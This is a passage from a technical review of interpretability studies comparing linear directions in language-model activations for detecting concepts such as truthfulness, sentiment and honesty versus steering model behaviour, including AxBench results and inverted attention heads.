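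The order of the two optima stayed the same in every case after this change, but that doesn't guarantee that the mean difference steers better. With matched texts, the direction at λ = τ steered truthfulness in Gemma 30% more strongly than the mean difference did. The ratio is high mostly because dropping an instruction from the prompt cut the mean difference's effect from 0.56 to 0.19 nats.

The steering in these experiments was weak. In the original runs, steering along the mean difference multiplied the odds of a positive word by 1.8 to 2.3, and a change in the answer margin does not necessarily change the model's answer. At budgets from a quarter of the original to four times the original, the best steering direction still lay at 3τ or beyond for both concepts in every model. The experiments did not test much stronger steering, such as steering that rewrites a whole reply.

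### Predicting the steering curve

Suppose the behaviour responds only to the part of a push along Δμ, so g is proportional to Δμ. The ratio of a ridge direction's effect to the mean difference's effect is then the cosine between the two directions times the ratio of the push lengths the side-effect budget allows them, ridge to mean difference. Both factors can be measured without steering toward the concept.

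Near the best detector, the cosine was 0.25 to 0.46 and the budget allowed a push only 1.3 to 1.5 times as long, so the formula predicts weak steering there. The formula correctly located the best steering region for both concepts in all three models, and its predictions correlated with the measured curves at 0.91 to 1.00. Some of that correlation is expected, because both curves equal 1 at the mean difference by construction and mostly rise toward it.

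Comparing individual values is a stricter test of the formula. For truthfulness in Qwen at 10τ, the predicted effect was 0.79 and the measured effect was 0.80. For sentiment at 100τ, the predicted effects were 1.12 in LLaMA and 1.19 in Qwen, while the measured effects were 1.29 and 1.51. In Gemma the formula was too low almost everywhere. For truthfulness at 10τ, for example, it predicted 0.53 and the measured effect was 1.07. Gemma's mean difference contains a large component that is useful for neither detection nor steering, which lowers its cosine with every useful direction. So g ∝ Δμ is a decent approximation for truthfulness in two models but a poor one elsewhere.

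### Other layers, and a third concept

Sadeghi and Becker repeated the test at ten depths in each model. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best steering region lay closer to the mean difference than the best detection region did, and in 55 of those the two regions did not overlap. The exception was an early layer of LLaMA where the mean difference didn't steer truthfulness at all. Intermediate directions steered sentiment better than the mean difference at every layer where the mean difference worked, but the sweep used the unmatched texts, so it doesn't show what causes the improvement.

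Layers that are good for detection can be useless for steering. In LLaMA, the best AUROC for truthfulness was 0.960 at layer 14 and still 0.937 at layer 28, but the steering effect of the mean difference fell from 0.33 to 0.01 nats. This would make sense if the information remains in the activations after the model has finished using it. Choosing a layer by its AUROC can therefore weaken steering more than choosing the wrong estimator.

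The separation was weaker for a third concept, whether the model could produce a correct answer to a trivia question. Steering toward "unknown" makes a model say "I don't know" more often. On questions where the model was wrong and inconsistent, the mean difference raised the rate of such replies by 44 percentage points in LLaMA, 30 in Qwen and 18 in Gemma. The detector raised it by 32, 28 and 18 points. The gap may be small because the cross-validated detector used λ between 3τ and 32τ, which is already partway toward the mean difference. The labels may also contribute, since the model had already declined to answer most questions in the "unknown" class.

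The difference between functionals and displacements also mattered when Sadeghi and Becker moved directions between models. They fitted linear maps from one model's activations to another's on neutral text. A displacement goes through the forward map, and a functional through the transpose of the reverse map. Carried as a displacement, Gemma's mean difference steered LLaMA and Qwen 62 to 81% as strongly as their own mean differences. Carried as a functional, it had almost no effect (−13% to 7%). Detectors moved into Gemma showed the reverse pattern, keeping 86 to 91% of their above-chance AUROC as functionals and at most 17% as displacements.

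These results come from three models, and for truthfulness the estimation and test questions came from the same dataset. The directions were all computed in closed form, so a trained logistic probe could behave differently.

### AxBench: 500 concepts and trained probes

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested trained probes on 500 concepts taken from the labels of sparse autoencoder features. Each concept had 144 training texts. GPT-4o-mini wrote the responses that contained the concept, and the model under study, Gemma-2-2B or Gemma-2-9B, wrote those without it. The detection test included harder negatives, in which a related word appears in a different sense.

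For steering, they added each direction while the model answered ordinary instructions. The steering score is the harmonic mean of ratings from 0 to 2 that Xenos and colleagues also used. Each method got the best of 14 strengths for each concept, chosen on half of the instructions and scored on the rest. These are averages over two layers in each model:

| Method | Detection AUROC | Steering score |
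| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean difference | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1, trained for both uses | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| SAE feature chosen by AUROC | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Vector trained only to steer | 0.912 | 0.026 |
| Principal component of differences | 0.712 | 0.127 |
| SAE feature chosen by label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Principal component of positive examples | 0.652 | 0.105 |
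| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |

The mean difference and the linear probe detected concepts equally well, but the mean difference scored more than twice as high for steering. Detection scores didn't predict the steering order of the weaker methods either. The principal component of the positive examples was a much worse detector than the probe but steered slightly better. Picking SAE features by their AUROC instead of their label raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but did not improve steering.

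The mean difference was much closer to the best detectors in AxBench than in Sadeghi and Becker's study, probably because AxBench's concepts are easy to spot from vocabulary. A classifier that counted words and used no activations reached 0.914. The two studies also scored texts differently. Wu and colleagues combined the scores of all tokens, describing the combination as a maximum in one place and a mean in another. Sadeghi and Becker used the last token's score, and switching to the maximum lowered their AUROC by 0.04 to 0.10 for both concepts in every model. AxBench's training data also have a confound, since a different model wrote the positive examples. All the supervised methods share this confound, so it can't easily explain the gap between the probe and the mean difference.

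In later work by Jørgensen and Hansen, sparse autoencoder features labelled from forum tags steered nearly as well as LoRA on several forums, so the low scores for sparse autoencoders in the table partly reflect bad labels. Absolute scores also shift between set-ups, so only comparisons within one study are safe. For example, the mean difference in Gemma-2-9B scored 0.48 in Xenos and colleagues' experiments on AxBench, but 0.16 to 0.32 in Wu and colleagues' experiments.

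### Detectors that push the wrong way

A steering direction with the wrong sign is worse than a weak one. In *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026) looked for mean differences that detect a concept well but suppress it when added. They studied five concepts, including refusal, truthfulness and short-sightedness, using the outputs of single attention heads in Gemma 3 12B, Qwen 2.5 14B and Olmo 3 7B.

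For each model and concept, they steered heads whose mean difference had a high AUROC, usually above 0.85, at more than 40 strengths. They kept the three vectors with the strongest inverted effect and the three with the strongest normal effect, then measured all 90 vectors again on test data. Many of the inverted effects persisted. In Qwen, one vector for wealth-seeking had an AUROC of 0.97, but the model chose wealth-seeking answers less and less often as the strength rose. Because the search selected for inversion, these counts do not show how common such heads are.

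This is compatible with Belrose's theorem, which says that every later linear readout that predicts the labels responds positively to Δμ. The theorem covers a push on everything the readout uses, and one head is only part of that. Suppose two heads each output a single number, with a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.8 within each class, and the concept raises the first output by 3 and the second by 2. The best linear readout of both is Σ_W⁻¹Δμ, which is proportional to (7, −2). The second head has an AUROC of 0.92 by itself, but the readout gives it a negative weight, using it as a suppressor, so raising its output alone lowers the estimate of the concept. Pushing both heads by (3, 2) still raises the estimate. This is only one way the inversion could arise, and Torop and colleagues don't establish what causes it in real models.

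They find inverted heads by measuring the sign of the steering effect inside the network. They steer one head, record how the concept scores of good detectors in later layers change, divide by the normal spread of those scores, and average the slopes. A negative average suggests an inverted head. This method needs no generated text, and it separated the 45 inverted vectors from the 45 normal ones with an AUROC of 0.91. They then applied it to inference-time intervention, which steers the heads that detect a concept best. Flipping the heads with a negative average improved 27 of 30 results, by between 0.9% and 138%, so choosing heads by detection had evidently been adding some vectors that worked against the rest.

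The same problem can occur in the whole residual stream. Galeone and colleagues steered with two directions that both detected invented entities almost perfectly. The mean difference made refusals rarer, while a direction built from output weights for cautious and confident opening words lowered the share of made-up answers from about 70% to about 40%. A near-perfect AUROC therefore didn't determine even the sign of the steering effect.

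The direction built to promote refusal was a mediocre detector, with an AUROC of about 0.7. Its cosine with the detector from the output weights was between 0.12 and 0.20 in four models, even though one of them refused every question about an invented entity and others often made up an answer. The angle between two directions evidently predicts a model's behavior poorly.

Rotating the detector 15° toward the refusal direction raised refusals from 13% to 60% on 30 questions about plausible inventions, such as a treaty that never existed. It caused one wrong refusal on 55 questions about real things. A mixed direction can therefore work, but this result doesn't show whether mixing helped. Galeone and colleagues chose the angle on 20 easier questions, where every angle from 0° to 90° gave refusal rates of 80 to 90%, and they report no other angle on the 30 harder ones.

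### Whether separation predicts steerability

If detection and steering were closely linked, concepts with well-separated activations should also be the easiest to steer. Studies disagree about this.

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* compares 36 multiple-choice datasets about assistant behaviour in Llama 2-7B-Chat. It measures separation as the gap between the class means along the mean difference, divided by the spread. Datasets with better separation had larger steering effects on held-out prompts and fewer prompts on which steering backfired. Agreement between the individual activation differences also predicted success. Bhattarai and Alhanai's signal-to-noise ratio, which also divides by the spread, correlated at 0.76 with steering in six models.

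Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, found no relationship between detection and steering across 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B, from writing in capitals to imitating Marie Curie. The correlation was −0.045. With 50 data points, the 95% interval is roughly −0.32 to 0.24, so a strong positive relationship with their measure is unlikely.

The disagreement probably comes from Bas and Novak's measure, a raw difference between positive and negative examples that is not divided by the spread. They describe it as a difference in activations in one place and in trait scores in another. A raw activation difference can be large because of sampling error or an irrelevant direction of high variance. There is a hint of this in their results, where the raw difference shrank while steering improved with more training examples. They also scored steering by the average strength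 of the trait in the steered text, not by the change from the unsteered model, so a behaviour that the model shows without steering could score well.

Both positive studies share a weakness with Bhattarai and Alhanai's test, because concepts with a longer mean difference also got a longer steering vector. In the 36 datasets, the more steerable behaviours had larger activation differences. Separation relative to spread probably helps predict which concepts will steer well, but less than the raw correlations suggest.

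A concept that activations represent clearly may be easier both to detect and to steer with any estimator. A perfect correlation between detection and steering across concepts would therefore not show that better detectors steer better. Within a single concept, moving from the mean difference toward λ = τ improves detection and usually weakens steering.

### One direction for both uses

Sometimes a single direction serves both purposes. Galeone and colleagues' vector for plain JSON output both detected and controlled the format. Herbster and colleagues used one logistic-regression direction for honesty in Llama-3.3-70B to decide which tokens needed steering and then to steer them. When a system prompt told the model to be dishonest, the steering recovered much of its honesty and kept the text coherent. They report that the direction lay close to the mean difference at all layers.

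That agreement may be largely due to the small sample. The study used 50 scenarios with one honest and one dishonest response each, which gives 100 points in 8,192 dimensions. When there are far fewer examples than dimensions and the variance is spread widely, the examples deviate from their class means in nearly perpendicular directions and all lie about equally far from the best separating plane. A maximum-margin classifier then weights them almost equally, so its direction is close to the difference between the class means. A strong regularization penalty has a similar effect. The two directions could differ more with more data, so their closeness doesn't show that the network represents honesty along the same direction through which honesty affects its output. The study also didn't test whether another direction would have steered better.

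ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, is a stronger counterexample. It learns one vector w for both detection and steering. The detection score of a token is hᵀw, with negative values set to zero. During training, the method multiplies w by the average of the k highest scores in the text, adds the result to every token's activation, and adjusts w to make the model more likely to write the positive responses. A penalty keeps the remaining scores small. ReFT-r1 steered best in the benchmark and, averaged over layers, statistically tied with the best detectors.

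ReFT-r1 is trained through the later layers, so it has information about g that an estimator based on activations lacks. This can't be the whole explanation, since the vector trained only to steer had the same information and came last. Unlike the others, that vector had no constraint on its length, and Wu and colleagues found it hard to use when they constrained its length. In a late layer of Gemma-2-9B, ReFT-r1's AUROC dropped to 0.869 and its steering score to 0.401.

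In these cases, the best direction for detection can still differ from the best direction for steering, because detection performance often changes little near its optimum. In LLaMA, raising λ from τ to 10τ lowered AUROC for truthfulness by only 0.0065, while the steering effect rose from 21% to 74% of the mean difference's effect. When many directions detect almost equally well, one can choose among them by how well they steer.

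### What a fair comparison holds fixed

The result of comparing steering directions can depend on the lengths chosen for the steering vectors. In the three-variance example with g = Σ_W⁻¹Δμ and F = I, LDA is by construction the best steering direction. The table gives the first-order effect gᵀw in this example under three common rules for choosing the length.

| Length of the push | Mean difference | LDA |
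| --- | --- | --- |
| 1, which gives equal side effects here | 1.4 | 10.0 |
| The gap between class means along the direction | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| One standard deviation along the direction | 10.0 | 1.4 |

The network and the two directions are the same in every row, but LDA does seven times better than the other direction, equally well, or seven times worse, depending on the row. Comparing the directions at equal length is fair only when F is a multiple of the identity. In a real network, one has to either measure the side effect and match the directions on it, as Sadeghi and Becker did, or use each direction at the strength that gets the best score under a metric that penalizes bad text, as in AxBench.

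The choice of unrelated text also matters. Sadeghi and Becker also tried rotating activations toward a direction instead of adding it, with a gate that set the size of each rotation. For truthfulness in Qwen, the gate's average opening with the 10τ direction was 0.04 on neutral sentences and 0.16 on the truthfulness texts. With the mean difference, it was 0.89 and 0.67. Matching side effects on neutral sentences therefore favoured the 10τ direction here. Measuring K on prompts from the task, at tokens where the concept is irrelevant, would reveal this bias.

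Detection and steering should be compared at the same layer and token position, and on the same kind of text. In the matched sentiment runs, for example, using the same texts lowered the effect of the direction at λ = τ from 76–100% of the mean difference's effect to 22–54%. Each estimator also needs a properly tuned λ, because comparing an unregularized probe with the mean difference mixes any harm from covariance correction with harm from overfitting. The data used to choose λ, the steering strength and the sign must be separate from the data used to report the effect.

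A random direction with the same side effect as the direction being tested is a useful baseline. In Sadeghi and Becker's trivia experiment, pushing activations in random directions raised "I don't know" replies on uncertain questions by 7 points in LLaMA, 9 in Qwen and 1 in Gemma. If the tested direction does no better than a random one, the result shows only that the model was easy to disturb.
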